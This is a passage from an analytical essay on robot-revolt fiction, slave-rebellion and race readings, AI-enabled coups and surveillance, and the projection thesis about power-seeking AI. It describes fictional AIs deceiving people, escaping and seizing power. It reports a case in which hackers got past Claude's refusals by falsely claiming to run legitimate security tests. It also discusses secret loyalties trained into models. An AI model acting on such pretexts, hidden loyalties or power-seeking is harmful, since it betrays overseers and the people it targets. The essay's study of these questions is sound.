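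Audiences in the 1920s had good reason to see the robots as workers. Mookerjee (2016), in *Robots and Revolution*, relates Čapek's play to the strikes that spread across Europe before 1914 and the Russian Revolution of 1917. The robots seize telegraphs, railways and ships, and they form the lowest rank of the working class because they earn no wages. Endersby finds an earlier model in the "Iron Man", a spinning machine that British mill owners installed in the 1830s to stop strikes. Its admirer Andrew Ure hoped that such machines would teach workers to be docile. Čapek's robots begin as the docile workers Ure wanted, but when they refuse orders, the owners have nobody to replace them with.

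### Four later revolts

In *From R.U.R. to Westworld*, Poynton (2023) connects Čapek's play with a television series made about a century later, and argues that most of the recent stories about robot rebellion follow the same model. Androids, or robots in human form, begin without awareness and gain it through pain, suffering and memory. They then understand that they are subjugated and revolt together. In *R.U.R.*, the pain comes from the company, where Gall works on pain nerves "for industrial reasons", so that robots will stop putting their hands into the machinery.

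*Battlestar Galactica* (2003–2009) begins forty years after a war between people and the Cylons, machines that people had built as servants to make life easier. The Cylons rebelled, agreed to an armistice and left. They now return with nuclear weapons and bodies that look human. About 50,000 people escape in a fleet of ships. The humanlike Cylons believe in one God, and they want to take humanity's place as God's children and have children of their own. Shortly before the attack, William Adama, commander of the warship *Galactica*, warns that people cannot play God and then disown what they have made.

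The series keeps changing who oppresses whom. The crew of another warship, the *Pegasus*, torture and rape a captured Cylon. Later the Cylons decide their attack was a mistake and occupy a human settlement, supposedly for everyone's good. Some of the humans become suicide bombers. The humanlike Cylons keep slaves of their own, the metal Centurions, whose minds they have restricted to make them obey. In the finale, humans and rebel Cylons settle together on a planet that turns out to be our Earth, and they let the Centurions leave in a ship. In the last scene, set 150,000 years later in modern New York, two angelic figures wonder whether it will all happen again.

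In *Ex Machina* (2015), the robots belong to one man rather than a whole civilisation. Nathan, who runs the world's largest search engine, builds female robots in a remote house, locks them up and replaces each model with a better one. A recording shows a robot called Jade demanding her freedom and beating on the door until her arms fall apart. Another, Kyoko, cooks for Nathan and sleeps with him. He invites a young programmer, Caleb, to judge whether the latest model, Ava, is conscious, but is really testing whether she can use Caleb to escape. She succeeds, and she and Kyoko stab Nathan, who destroys Kyoko before he dies. Ava then covers her mechanical body with skin from earlier models, leaves Caleb locked in the house and goes to watch people at a busy city crossing, as she had told him she wanted to.

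In *Westworld* (2016–2022), Arnold Weber and Robert Ford build lifelike androids called hosts for a Wild West theme park. Guests pay to shoot and rape the hosts, and staff repair their bodies and wipe their memories so other guests can do it again. Arnold comes to believe the hosts are conscious and dies trying to stop the park from opening. Ford takes decades to agree, and concludes that the hosts had to suffer before they could become conscious. He lets the host Dolores shoot him at a gala and start a massacre.

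At first the hosts mainly want to escape. Some flee into a virtual world, but a copy of Dolores, who has taken the body of the executive Charlotte Hale, eventually enslaves humanity and runs its cities as parks for hosts. Another host then starts a war of all against all that kills almost everyone. In the last episode Dolores prepares a final test in the virtual world, with survival at stake. HBO cancelled the series before showing the result.

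*The Creator* (2023) moves the conflict to Asia. Robots once worked for Americans too, but the United States blames AI for a nuclear explosion in Los Angeles and bans it. It then hunts the robots and humanlike "simulants" who live among people in New Asia, bombing them from a space station. Joshua, an American soldier, comes to destroy a secret weapon and finds that it is Alphie, a simulant child who can control machines at a distance and whom his own wife designed. A simulant tells him that a human coding error caused the explosion. When someone offers Alphie food, she asks for robots to be free. She and Joshua destroy the station, and he dies. The machines of New Asia celebrate and have no wish to conquer America.

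### Slavery, empire and guilt

Critics have compared these plots with particular rebellions. Charles Mudede, writing in The Stranger, a Seattle newspaper, traces their power to American slavery and class struggle. Slaves in the United States and the Caribbean were capital that could think and talk, and the runaway androids of *Blade Runner* (1982) are also someone's expensive property. After the slaves of Haiti freed themselves, France demanded 150 million gold francs to compensate their former owners. For Mudede, the fear of machines is partly a fear that they will do to their owners what the Haitians did to theirs. *Rise, O Machines*, a 2014 essay in Popular Science, compares the Cylons with Nat Turner, whose 1831 rebellion in Virginia killed 57 white people, including children. The essay doesn't excuse the Cylons' massacre or Turner's, but argues that the horror of slavery led to that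 of the revolt.

Colonial rule also appears in the plots. *The Creator* resembles a Vietnam War film, with American soldiers searching Asian villages for an enemy who looks like everyone else. In *R.U.R.* (1920), Domin already thinks like a colonial governor. After the first reports of revolt, he plans a factory in every country to make robots of different colours and languages, who will hate one another too much to unite.

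It is harder to show that the plots express guilt. A writer may choose a slave revolt because it is exciting, or because it gives the machines an obvious reason to fight. Čapek's nearest models were serfs and factory workers, while the comparisons with Haiti and Nat Turner come from American critics writing much later. The best evidence for guilt is that writers so often give the machines a real grievance when a malfunction would be enough to start a war. But people have also compared robots to slaves without any sign of shame. *Black feminism and Artificial Intelligence* cites the sociologist Ruha Benjamin on an old advertisement that showed a robot servant with the words "Slavery will be back".

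Some hostile machines are not slaves. Popular Science treats Skynet and Colossus as exceptions, since nobody mistreats them before they attack, and notes that Colossus sounds like a plantation owner who knows what is best for his charges. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, a computational study, associates humanlike AI with racial discrimination and slave labour, and machinelike AI with loss of control. Hermann similarly distinguishes robots that represent mistreated people from computers that represent overwhelming systems. The slave-revolt reading therefore explains Ava and the Cylons much better than Skynet.

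### Who plays the rebel?

White actors play many of these slaves, which is odd if the stories recall the enslavement of Africans. In "The Whiteness of AI" (2020), Cave and Dihal discussed examples including Ava, the Terminator and the androids of *Blade Runner*, whose story closely follows a slave rebellion. The casting cannot be explained only by white film-makers treating white as the default, because Western science fiction has often given alien villains Asian features. Cave and Dihal argued that Western culture has long associated whiteness with intelligence, professional work and power, so white audiences who imagine superior beings imagine better versions of themselves. They also suggested that white robot servants allow a fantasy of leisure without the women of colour whose housework often makes it possible.

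Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) rejects this approach and argues that AI is essentially the automation of mathematics and logic. That describes computers fairly well, but it doesn't explain why a filmmaker cast one actor rather than another.

A better objection is that the casts are more mixed than Cave and Dihal's account implies. In *Ex Machina*, the Hispanic actor Oscar Isaac plays Nathan, whose robots include Black and Asian women. In *Westworld*, the Black actors Thandiwe Newton and Jeffrey Wright play two of the main hosts. Park (2021), in *More than Skin Deep*, also asked for closer attention to gender and to the different ways writers present whiteness. In response, Cave and Dihal (2021), in *Race and AI*, distinguished varied portrayals from diverse ones, arguing that white characters and machines can be almost anything while people of colour get a narrow range of stereotyped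 roles. *Ex Machina* supports them, since the Japanese Kyoko serves in silence and dies, while the white Ava escapes wearing an Asian robot's skin. *The Creator* fits their argument less easily, because its mostly Asian simulants include monks, soldiers, police officers and a saviour.

Many of the machine servants are also female. *Paradoxes of Perfection*, a chapter of *Artificial Women*, describes mechanical slave girls that the medieval engineer al-Jazari designed to fill a king's glass with wine. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, when Helena asks Domin why he makes female robots, he says that customers are used to women as servants, saleswomen and stenographers.

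Rachel Adams applied this history to the scheme of four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal published in 2019. She argues that when a machine is female, the hopes and fears it arouses are hard to separate. On this reading, companies give assistants such as Siri and Alexa traditionally feminine qualities to reconcile the two, because a powerful new technology seems less alarming if it behaves like an obliging woman. This can go wrong, as it does in *Ex Machina*, where Nathan based Ava's face on Caleb's pornography searches, and the features that attract Caleb also make him easy to manipulate.

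Critics disagree about what the female rebel stands for. The coda of *Artificial Women* recalls an older reading of the robot Maria in *Metropolis* (1927), in which men project their fear of women's sexuality onto technology. Some feminist theorists have seen Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina*, as a woman who rejects men's control to survive. Both readings fit the film, since a man who fears women's sexuality would dread a woman who escapes men's control.

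### Objections to the comparison

Comparing a machine to an enslaved person may trivialise what the person suffered. Mudede traces the comparison to its source and calls it wrongheaded. He thinks it reflects how relations between people appear in an economy that treats everything as a commodity, not how they really are. A slave who ran away was not a faulty product, as a robot vacuum cleaner that left home to look for the meaning of life would be. *Popular Science* offers a possible reply, that the best robot stories are really about the harm done by dehumanising anyone over arbitrary differences. This reply works for stories that turn the audience's attention back to people, but less well for *Westworld*, which condemns guests who enjoy watching hosts suffer while entertaining its own viewers with similar suffering.

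The plot can also make the former slave look like a menace. Slave-owners warned that freed people would massacre them, and a story in which freed robots do so may seem to prove them right. *R.U.R.* can be criticized for this. Helena puts the robot Radius in the library to educate him and later saves him from destruction, and he then leads the extermination of humanity. Endersby compares the episode to slave-owners' attempts to keep their slaves from reading.

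Writers can give the rebels believable motives without excusing what they do, as *Battlestar Galactica* does. *The Creator* goes further and makes its machines almost entirely innocent. This avoids the stereotype, but it means the audience never has to decide whether rebels who have committed terrible crimes still deserve their freedom.

The third objection is that the comparison assumes machines can suffer, and real ones may not. This hardly matters if the robot's pain represents somebody else's, but it matters a great deal if the stories are supposed to show how people should treat real machines. *The Virtuous Servant Owner* defends the idea of the robot as a slave on the grounds that automation would free people from their burdens. It also discusses two warnings that apply even if machines feel nothing. Mark Coeckelbergh argues that masters who rely on robots become dependent and lose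 touch with nature. LaGrandeur describes a "slave revolt" in which people hand over so much control that they no longer understand what their systems are doing.

The possibility of suffering is still hard to dismiss because nobody has a reliable test for it. When Helena asks Domin how he knows that robots have no soul, he says that they are very neat inside.

### Justice or stronger chains?

If people fear machines because they expect to deserve the machines' revenge, the obvious remedy is to treat the machines justly. Stronger restraints make more sense if people fear them only as a powerful enemy. e-flux's *Will AI Remember the Days of Slavery?* describes one such restraint, keeping robots as dumb as possible, but points out that a dumb machine cannot manage people's affairs for them.

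Restraints fail in all four stories. Nathan's locks open, the hosts recover their memories and the American space station falls. The Centurions obey only until a rebel Cylon removes the devices that restrict their minds. This is weak evidence against restraints, because the stories would have little plot if the restraints held. *Battlestar Galactica* also includes a precaution that works. Adama's ship survives the first attack because he had refused to let anyone network its computers.

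The endings offer mixed evidence that treating machines justly brings peace. In *The Creator*, peace seems possible as soon as the bombing stops, but the machines had never wanted revenge. *Battlestar Galactica* is a better test because the Cylons have something to avenge. After forty years of freedom and separation, they still want to kill their former masters. Peace comes only after years of war, when humans and Cylons agree to live together and free the Centurions, with no guarantee that the Centurions won't return.

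In *Westworld*, justice comes too late. Dolores gives up her revenge and helps to destroy a computer system that directed human lives, but her copy takes control of humanity anyway. *Ex Machina* fits the prediction worst, since Ava leaves Caleb to die even though he is the only person who tries to free her. He may have wanted a grateful girlfriend more than he wanted Ava to be free, and she had little reason to trust a man who knew what she was.

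In *R.U.R.*, Helena comes to the island to demand freedom and wages for the robots. The managers laugh at her, and nobody tries either in the ten years before the revolt. So the revolt doesn't show that kindness fails too, even though Radius owes his life to Helena.

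## Could AI magnify the power of some people over others, as some of these stories suggest?

In *R.U.R.*, governments buy robots as soldiers and use them against civilians before any robot organises a revolt. Many later stories spend little time on this stage, when the machines still do what their owners want. Four works that spend more time on it are *I, Robot* (2004), *Captain America: The Winter Soldier* (2014), the television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) and the last two *Mission: Impossible* films (2023 and 2025). In these, much of the danger comes from who controls the machine or what order it enforces. Researchers now make a similar argument about real AI.

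### Four machines and their sponsors

In *I, Robot*, the company U.S. Robotics gives its central computer, VIKI, nearly everything it needs to take over Chicago. Every robot the company sells must obey a law against injuring humans or letting them come to harm through inaction. The company is putting a new model into homes across the country, with a permanent link to headquarters for updates. VIKI extends the law from individual people to humanity as a whole, then uses the link to make the new robots impose a curfew. Del Spooner, the detective on the case, suspects the head of the company. VIKI is the actual culprit and kills the man, but Spooner's suspicion is reasonable because anyone in control of headquarters could have sent the robots the same orders.

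The conspirators in *The Winter Soldier* belong to Hydra, a secret organisation inside the security agency SHIELD. Their plan, Project Insight, is to kill people from the air with three flying warships. An algorithm chooses the victims using their bank records, medical histories, voting patterns and e-mails. SHIELD supplies the ships and the data, and a council of governments approves the project because it believes the targets will be terrorists. In fact, the targets are anyone likely to oppose Hydra. When Captain America tells the staff over the loudspeakers what the ships are for, a young technician refuses to launch them, even with a gun to his head, so one of the conspirators launches them himself.

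*Person of Interest* has two rival systems. Harold Finch, a programmer, builds the first, the Machine, for the US government after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It watches cameras and listens to calls to predict terrorist attacks. Finch distrusts the government, so he seals the system and lets it give officials only a person's Social Security number, which leaves them to find out why the number came up. The second system, Samaritan, has no such limit. The company that controls it stages a bombing to frighten officials into handing over the government's surveillance feeds, and also provides armed agents. Once the head of the company, John Greer, has the means to rule the country, he asks Samaritan for its commands.

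The Entity, the AI in the *Mission: Impossible* films, begins as an American cyberweapon aimed at a Russian submarine. It gets loose and spreads through the computers of banks, armies and intelligence services. Its original code lies in the sunken submarine, where someone could use it to destroy the Entity, but most governments would rather own it. Their agents chase the two halves of a key to the wreck while the Entity grows stronger. By the second film, it is taking over the world's nuclear arsenals one country at a time. Ethan Hunt, the American agent who leads the fight against it, ends up with the captured Entity, and no other character has a way to check him, though the audience has good reason to trust him.

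Samaritan and the Entity acquire aims of their own, so their stories are about more than tools. But both, like VIKI, get their reach from people.

### The people a ruler needs

No ruler can repress a country alone. Soldiers have to fire, clerks have to keep the lists and informers have to report on their neighbours. Any of them can refuse, and those who don't dare to can still work slowly, warn a friend or talk to a journalist. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against East Germany's communist government. Armed police and soldiers were waiting, but they did not shoot, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

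Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that autocracies today can only be as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will tolerate. AI would remove this check if it could do the work well enough and would do it for whoever gave the orders. Amodei writes that autocracies using AI this way "would not have such limits."

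Amodei names four tools that worry him. Swarms of armed drones could defeat an army or follow every citizen around. Surveillance systems could read all of a country's communications and list the people who disagree with the government, including those who have never said so openly. An AI companion that knew someone for years could gradually change their opinions. And a ruler could consult what he calls a "virtual Bismarck", after the Prussian statesman, for advice on how to use the other three. Each tool would do a job that now takes many people, such as soldiers, censors, propagandists and ministers.

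*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies the argument to seizures of power, including in democracies. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Filan and Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute, discuss the paper, starting with how coups work without AI. Plotters need some of the armed forces to join them and most of the rest to stay in barracks. Anyone they approach might report them, and soldiers who think the coup will fail have a strong reason to stop it.

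The paper describes three ways AI could make this easier. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with systems that are loyal to him personally instead of to the law. Someone inside an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model that the army later adopts, and the model could pass it on to its successors if it helped build them. Or a few people could have sole use of the most capable systems for a time, and use them to plan, break into computers or design weapons.

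The first needs the least ingenuity, because a president can dismiss officials, install software and call it efficiency. The second would be the hardest to detect. All three require people to buy, install and maintain the machines while human soldiers still have the guns, and at that stage people can still refuse. A legislature could decline to pay for an army that answers to one man, but it would have to see the danger before the army was ready, and each purchase might look sensible by itself.

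The argument also assumes that the machines obey. Companies train their models to decline some requests, and Davidson and his co-authors want models to refuse to help with a coup. Such a model would refuse as the technician in *The Winter Soldier* does, and could do so in every office at once. A government that controlled the model's training could remove that refusal everywhere, but it would have to intimidate human technicians one at a time.

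An AI could disobey the plotters in a way that is worse for everyone. A reader on LessWrong, where *AI-enabled coups* also appeared, points out that people who seize power through AI have to trust it, because they can't easily use other people to control it at the same time. They would therefore make it easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself. Greer does this for Samaritan deliberately, but a real plotter might do it by accident.

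### What the Stasi's reading would cost today

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, shows how much labour surveillance used to take. By 1988 it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to the BStU, the German agency that looked after its files. Together they were about one in every 59 people in the country. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported the research behind the collaborator figure, which replaced an earlier estimate of 174,000.

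Some of the full-time staff read other people's letters. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of the organisation's records, officers in postal uniforms sat in hidden rooms in the country's 15 main sorting offices and checked the mail against boards of names and addresses. They inspected all international post more closely. Couriers took suspicious letters to Stasi buildings, where staff steamed them open, copied them and sealed them again, usually within twelve hours. The officers also kept a card index of who wrote to whom, and removed about 32 million West German marks from the mail between 1984 and 1989. The branch that did this work had 2,192 officers in October 1989.

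We can roughly estimate what the reading alone would cost with a language model. We assume that each officer read one letter every two minutes for eight hours a day, all year round, which is surely more than they managed. We also assume that each letter is 500 tokens long (tokens are the words and pieces of words that companies charge by) and that the model writes a 50-token note on it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model from 2025, had a list price of 10 cents per million tokens read and 40 cents per million written, so each letter would cost $0.00007. The last column of the table assumes, much less realistically, that every employee and informer did nothing but read letters.

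| | Mail officers only | All staff and informers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2,192 | 280,015 |
| Letters a day, at 240 each | 526,080 | 67.2 million |
| Letters a year | 192 million | 24.5 billion |
| Cost of a model reading them for a year | about $13,400 | about $1.7 million |

Paying the 91,015 full-time employees $20,000 a year each would cost about $1.8 billion, roughly a thousand times the larger figure. Even with a model that cost a hundred times as much, reading the 24.5 billion letters would cost about $170 million, less than a tenth of the wage bill.

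However, reading was only part of the work, and the sum leaves out the cost of obtaining the messages. Most are now electronic, so nobody has to open them by hand, but many are encrypted, and a government would need to break into phones or force companies to help. The sum also leaves out what happened to the people who wrote the letters. *Postkontrolle*, a chart from the Museum für Kommunikation Frankfurt, traces the process from opening a letter to comparing handwriting, questioning the writer and sometimes making an arrest. Stasi officers also broke into flats and intimidated dissidents. Informers reported conversations that nobody had written down, and a model can replace them only where there is a microphone.

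Mistakes would create more work. If the model wrongly flagged one letter in a thousand, the larger system would produce about 67,000 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, checking them would occupy some 1,400 people. That is half a per cent of the Stasi's workforce of 280,000, and a government could choose so few people for their loyalty much more carefully.

The Stasi's history also complicates the argument about refusal. *Citizen Spies* reports that most informers acted out of political conviction, and the organisation kept growing until nearly the end. For almost forty years, then, the need for human help did little to protect East Germans. It mattered in the autumn of 1989, when armed security forces in Leipzig did not shoot. Citizens began occupying Stasi offices in Erfurt that December and stormed the Berlin headquarters on 15 January 1990. Refusal seems to be a poor safeguard against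 everyday surveillance but a valuable one in a crisis. Losing it might therefore change daily life under a dictatorship very little but make the dictatorship much harder to end.

### Surveillance and control in 2025 and 2026

Governments already use AI to watch people, though so far mostly to help officials rather than replace them. Amodei cites the Chinese government's use of AI surveillance in its repression of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. In October 2025 the AI company OpenAI reported that it had banned a user, apparently connected to the Chinese government, who had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for tracking Uyghurs. The proposed system, which may not have been built, would have compared travel bookings with police records.

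Democracies also use AI to monitor people. Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department was starting to use AI to review the social-media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students. Officials wanted to find students who appeared to support Hamas or other groups the US lists as terrorists, and cancel their visas. They did not have to recruit large numbers of people to read the accounts. The Department of Homeland Security's list of its AI systems, published in January 2026, includes Mobile Fortify, an app that lets immigration officers identify people by pointing a phone at their faces. An officer still has to operate the app and decide what to do next.

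Spying on other countries has become more automated. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in at a handful of decision points. Claude was trained to refuse such work, but the hackers told it that it was working for a security firm doing legitimate tests. A human recruit might also have believed this story at first, but would perhaps have grown suspicious as the number of targets rose.

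In February 2026, Anthropic refused the US Defense Department's demand that it drop its contractual ban on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits. When machines do the work of officials, the power to refuse can pass from those officials to the companies that make the machines. A few executives then have a veto that once belonged to thousands of people, and they can lose a customer to a rival if they use it.

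These cases are good evidence that AI makes it cheaper to watch and sort people, but much weaker evidence that a government could already do without soldiers and police. They also resemble the practices that Hermann wants stories about AI to address, except that some of the software can now carry out long tasks by itself.

### Who answers for what the machine does?

After reunification, Germans could apply to the Stasi records agency (BStU) to read the files the Stasi had kept on them. They had no right to find out whether a neighbour or colleague had worked for the Stasi, but public and private bodies could request checks on certain people. DW reports that more than 111 kilometres of Stasi files survived, along with 41 million index cards. The files cover the Stasi's staff as well as their victims. If software had done the Stasi's work, there would be far fewer people to hold to account,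 and each of them could blame the software.

Pope Leo XIV has made human responsibility for AI one of his main themes. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) reports that he signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, on the condition of industrial workers. *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, published by Catholic World News in October 2026, reports that he told AI scientists to keep decisions about life, freedom and the use of force under human oversight. He also said that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure the responsibility of the people behind them.

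Leo's position fits these stories well. Hydra's leaders would be no less guilty if they had given their algorithm legal rights, and a court that blamed the algorithm would help them escape responsibility. But human oversight alone does not prevent domination, since a dictator who personally approved every drone strike would be exercising it. Amodei worries about too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. Preventing domination also depends on how many people have to agree to the use of force and whether any of them can safely refuse.

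### Would anything replace the lost check?

AI could help the governed as well as their rulers. A journalist can have a model search a million leaked documents, and a tenant can have one explain an eviction notice. Citizens could use the cheap AI reading from the Stasi calculation to review every contract their government signs. This hope drives the plot of *Person of Interest*, in which Finch and a few friends use the Machine to protect ordinary people and then to fight Samaritan.

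The hope is well founded where courts and newspapers work, because a citizen who uncovers an abuse there can act on it, but it offers much less to people in a police state. A dissident's model can draft an excellent complaint but can't stop an arrest, and it probably runs on a company's computers, where the police can ask to see the conversation. Finch's friends have a Machine about as powerful as the government's, which real dissidents lack.

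Rival holders of AI might also keep one another in check. Drones can shoot down drones, and better defences can counter better cyberattacks. A country that feared conquest could fall back on nuclear weapons. Amodei replies that the defences would need AI about as good as the attacker's, and that whoever was ahead in AI could keep extending their lead by using each generation to build the next. He is less sure about nuclear weapons. AI might find a way to locate submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches, and a country that lost its independence through surveillance and propaganda might never have a point at which a nuclear response made sense.

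Even a stable balance would mainly protect governments from one another. Amodei compares the result to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which three empires can't conquer each other but each oppresses its own people. In the *Mission: Impossible* films, the balance makes things worse because no government wants to destroy the Entity while a rival might capture it.

Amodei's proposals have the same problem. He would deny China advanced chips and give democracies the AI tools to defeat autocracies, while forbidding them to use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. He ranks democracies second among the possible abusers, after the Chinese Communist Party, and also lists AI companies. His plan would therefore strengthen some of the possible abusers he names, then rely on rules to restrain them. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* argues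 that he treats the commercial race as inevitable when leaders like him choose to take part in it. He would answer that an autocracy might win if democracies stopped. This is a serious reason, but every government in the *Mission: Impossible* films could give it too.

Institutions can adapt, as they have in the past. Countries that used to open letters freely now mostly require a warrant. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends Amodei's essay more for its remedies than for its warnings, and several of those remedies are institutional changes. Amodei suggests new civil-liberties laws, perhaps even a US constitutional amendment, and an international taboo on the worst uses of AI. Davidson and his co-authors propose having outsiders inspect models for secret loyalties and spreading access to the strongest systems among several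 bodies that could watch one another.

Existing law has gaps that became important only when AI could analyze speech and text on a large scale. The Fourth Amendment protects Americans against unreasonable searches, but Amodei thinks it would probably allow their government to record everything people say to each other in public. Few people worried about this when analyzing the recordings would have taken millions of listeners. Legislatures could close the gap, but in a later essay Amodei calls the machinery of policy "slow and rickety" and judges the first steps to be at least a year behind the technology. New laws would also depend on officials to enforce them, including against their own superiors, and a government that had replaced most of its officials with AI would have fewer people to do this.

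## Is the power-hungry machine a projection of the people who fear it?

When a government uses AI to watch its citizens, the wish for control belongs to the people in the government. Some writers think the same is true of machines that supposedly want power for themselves. According to this *projection thesis*, people who fear a power-hungry AI are attributing to it their own motives or their society's. The term comes from psychoanalysis, where projection means seeing in someone else a trait one would rather not notice in oneself.

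The projection thesis differs from a metaphorical reading of a film because it is about the beliefs of real people, including computer scientists. A critic can read Skynet as a metaphor for the military without knowing what anybody believes about computers. Supporters of the thesis usually conclude that real machines are not much of a threat.

### Three diagnoses

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) wrote that stories of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. Human goals came from natural selection, a competitive process which produced brains that combine reasoning with a desire to beat rivals and collect resources. Machines did not evolve this way, so in his view people who expect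 an intelligent machine to overthrow its makers are mistaking a human trait for a feature of intelligence.

Pinker's longer essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, traces the mistake to an analogy. People have domesticated or exterminated less intelligent animals, and technologically advanced societies have enslaved or destroyed others, so people assume that a machine more intelligent than they are would do the same to them. In the 2015 piece, Pinker also finds it telling that many prophets of doom never imagine an AI developing "along female lines", good at solving problems but with no desire to dominate anyone. He may not have meant this entirely seriously, since there is no more reason to expect a computer to resemble women than men.

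The science fiction writer Ted Chiang traces the fear to the technology industry instead. In 2017 Elon Musk described to *Vanity Fair* an AI designed to pick strawberries that keeps improving itself until it destroys civilisation and covers the Earth in strawberry fields. It does this without malice, because that is how to pick the most strawberries. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) argued that technologists find this plausible because they already know organisations that behave this way. A start-up pursues growth single-mindedly, tries to eliminate its competitors and leaves other people to deal with the damage. Chiang compares the AI's lack of an off switch to the internet companies' freedom from regulation.

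His argument needs a further premise, which he states only briefly: the idea of superintelligence is so vague that people could just as reasonably picture a kindly genie, or a mathematician who spends all its time on theorems nobody else can follow. If the evidence doesn't favour the strawberry picker, the reason for imagining it must lie in the people who do. Chiang concludes that Musk and the others have unconsciously created "a devil in their own image".

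Chiang considers the suspicion that technology companies spread fear of AI to distract people from their own conduct. He rejects it because Mark Zuckerberg, who had a great deal to distract people from, was complacent about AI. But Zuckerberg's complacency is also a problem for Chiang's own explanation, that technologists fear AI because they read their own attitude into it. Chiang quotes Facebook's former motto, "Move fast and break things," as an example of that attitude. If having the attitude produced the fear, Zuckerberg should have feared AI too.

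Heffernan begins with the AI industry's harms, which include disinformation, copyright violation, badly paid hidden labour, the concentration of wealth and, above all, damage to the climate and the natural world. On this account, people in the industry cannot admit their responsibility for these harms, so they unconsciously put a frightening machine in their place. Psychoanalysts call this *displacement*, the transfer of a feeling from its real object to a substitute. AI researchers warn, for example, that a superior machine might treat people as people have treated mountain gorillas. Heffernan complains that they see the destruction of other species as a sign of advanced intelligence rather than as a mistake that people are still making.

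The three writers disagree about what people should fear instead. Chiang worries about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon, and Heffernan about a rich industry that treats nature and human beings as things to control. Like Hermann, both fear domination by people. Pinker is not very worried about people either. He writes that a villain with a robot army would need a team of co-conspirators with "perfect secrecy, loyalty, and competence". That was reassuring in 2015, but Davidson and his co-authors worry about AI-enabled coups because AI could replace the team.

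### Companies as slow AIs

The British novelist Charles Stross also compares companies to AI, but he does not accuse anyone of projection. A commenter on Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, a 2018 blog post about Chiang's essay, explains that Stross calls corporations "slow AI" and uses their history to guess how AI on computers will develop. Another commenter recalls Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which hostile machines descended from automated trading systems drive humanity out of the inner solar system by being too good at economics.

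Comparing AI to a company explains how something can do harm in pursuit of a goal without hating anyone. A company can keep seeking profit after its founder dies, even if few of its employees care much about profit. It has no hormones and no evolved urge to dominate, although its employees may have both. This weakens Pinker's suggestion that only a creature with a primate's motives would behave ruthlessly. It also makes it easier to imagine unchecked power without a villain, since customers and neighbours can be at the mercy of a company even if everyone who works there is pleasant.

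The comparison doesn't explain why a computer would have a goal like profit. Companies get theirs from investors and the law. A company's employees can also resign, talk to journalists or refuse an order, and its decisions are slowed by meetings. An AI might have none of these limits. But it might also be easier to control, since its owners could test a copy of it before using it, which nobody can do with a company.

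It is also unclear why the comparison should be with companies. The commenter who recalled *Accelerando* found the idea insightful at first, but then decided that singling out companies took a lot of "motivated reasoning". Political parties pursue votes and armies pursue victory, often with as little regard for everything else, so the likeness alone does not show that the fear of AI is really a fear of capitalism.

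### Did the fear come from a comic novel?

If the fear of rogue machines is displaced, it is aimed at the wrong thing, so Heffernan needs to show that there is no good reason to fear them. As part of this case, Heffernan argues from history that the fear entered computing from fiction, and that computer scientists took a novelist's joke literally.

In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), the people of an imaginary country apply Darwin's theory of evolution to machines and conclude that machines will one day rule them. After years of disagreement over a mangle, a hand-cranked laundry wringer, they settle on a cut-off and destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. In a preface to the second edition, Butler called the argument about machines an example of the "specious misuse of analogy".

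Butler had already tried out the idea in an 1863 newspaper article. *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* quotes its closing call for "war to the death" against all machines and questions whether he was wholly serious. Still, he makes a serious complaint that more and more people spend their lives tending machines, like slaves, and have come to accept it. His machines do not hate anyone, but people have become too dependent on them to switch them off, as on Zion's engineering level. His complaint was fair as a description of factory work in 1863, whatever one thought about machines evolving.

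Alan Turing listed Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* among the references of his 1950 paper on machine intelligence. In a 1951 text, which Heffernan quotes, he predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He argued that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so people should expect them to take control at some stage, in the way Butler describes. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote in the 1960s that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. He found it curious that this point rarely came up outside science fiction, which he thought was sometimes worth taking seriously.

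These passages show that both men knew the idea from fiction and said so, but not that fiction was their evidence. Turing gives his reasons before he mentions Butler, and they concern the abilities of machines. His argument would be no weaker without *Erewhon*. It is not very strong, because he does not say why machines that think faster would want control or how they would get it, but that gap does not come from Butler. Turing also called his text "A Heretical Theory", so he may have enjoyed the comparison with a comic novel more than Heffernan allows.

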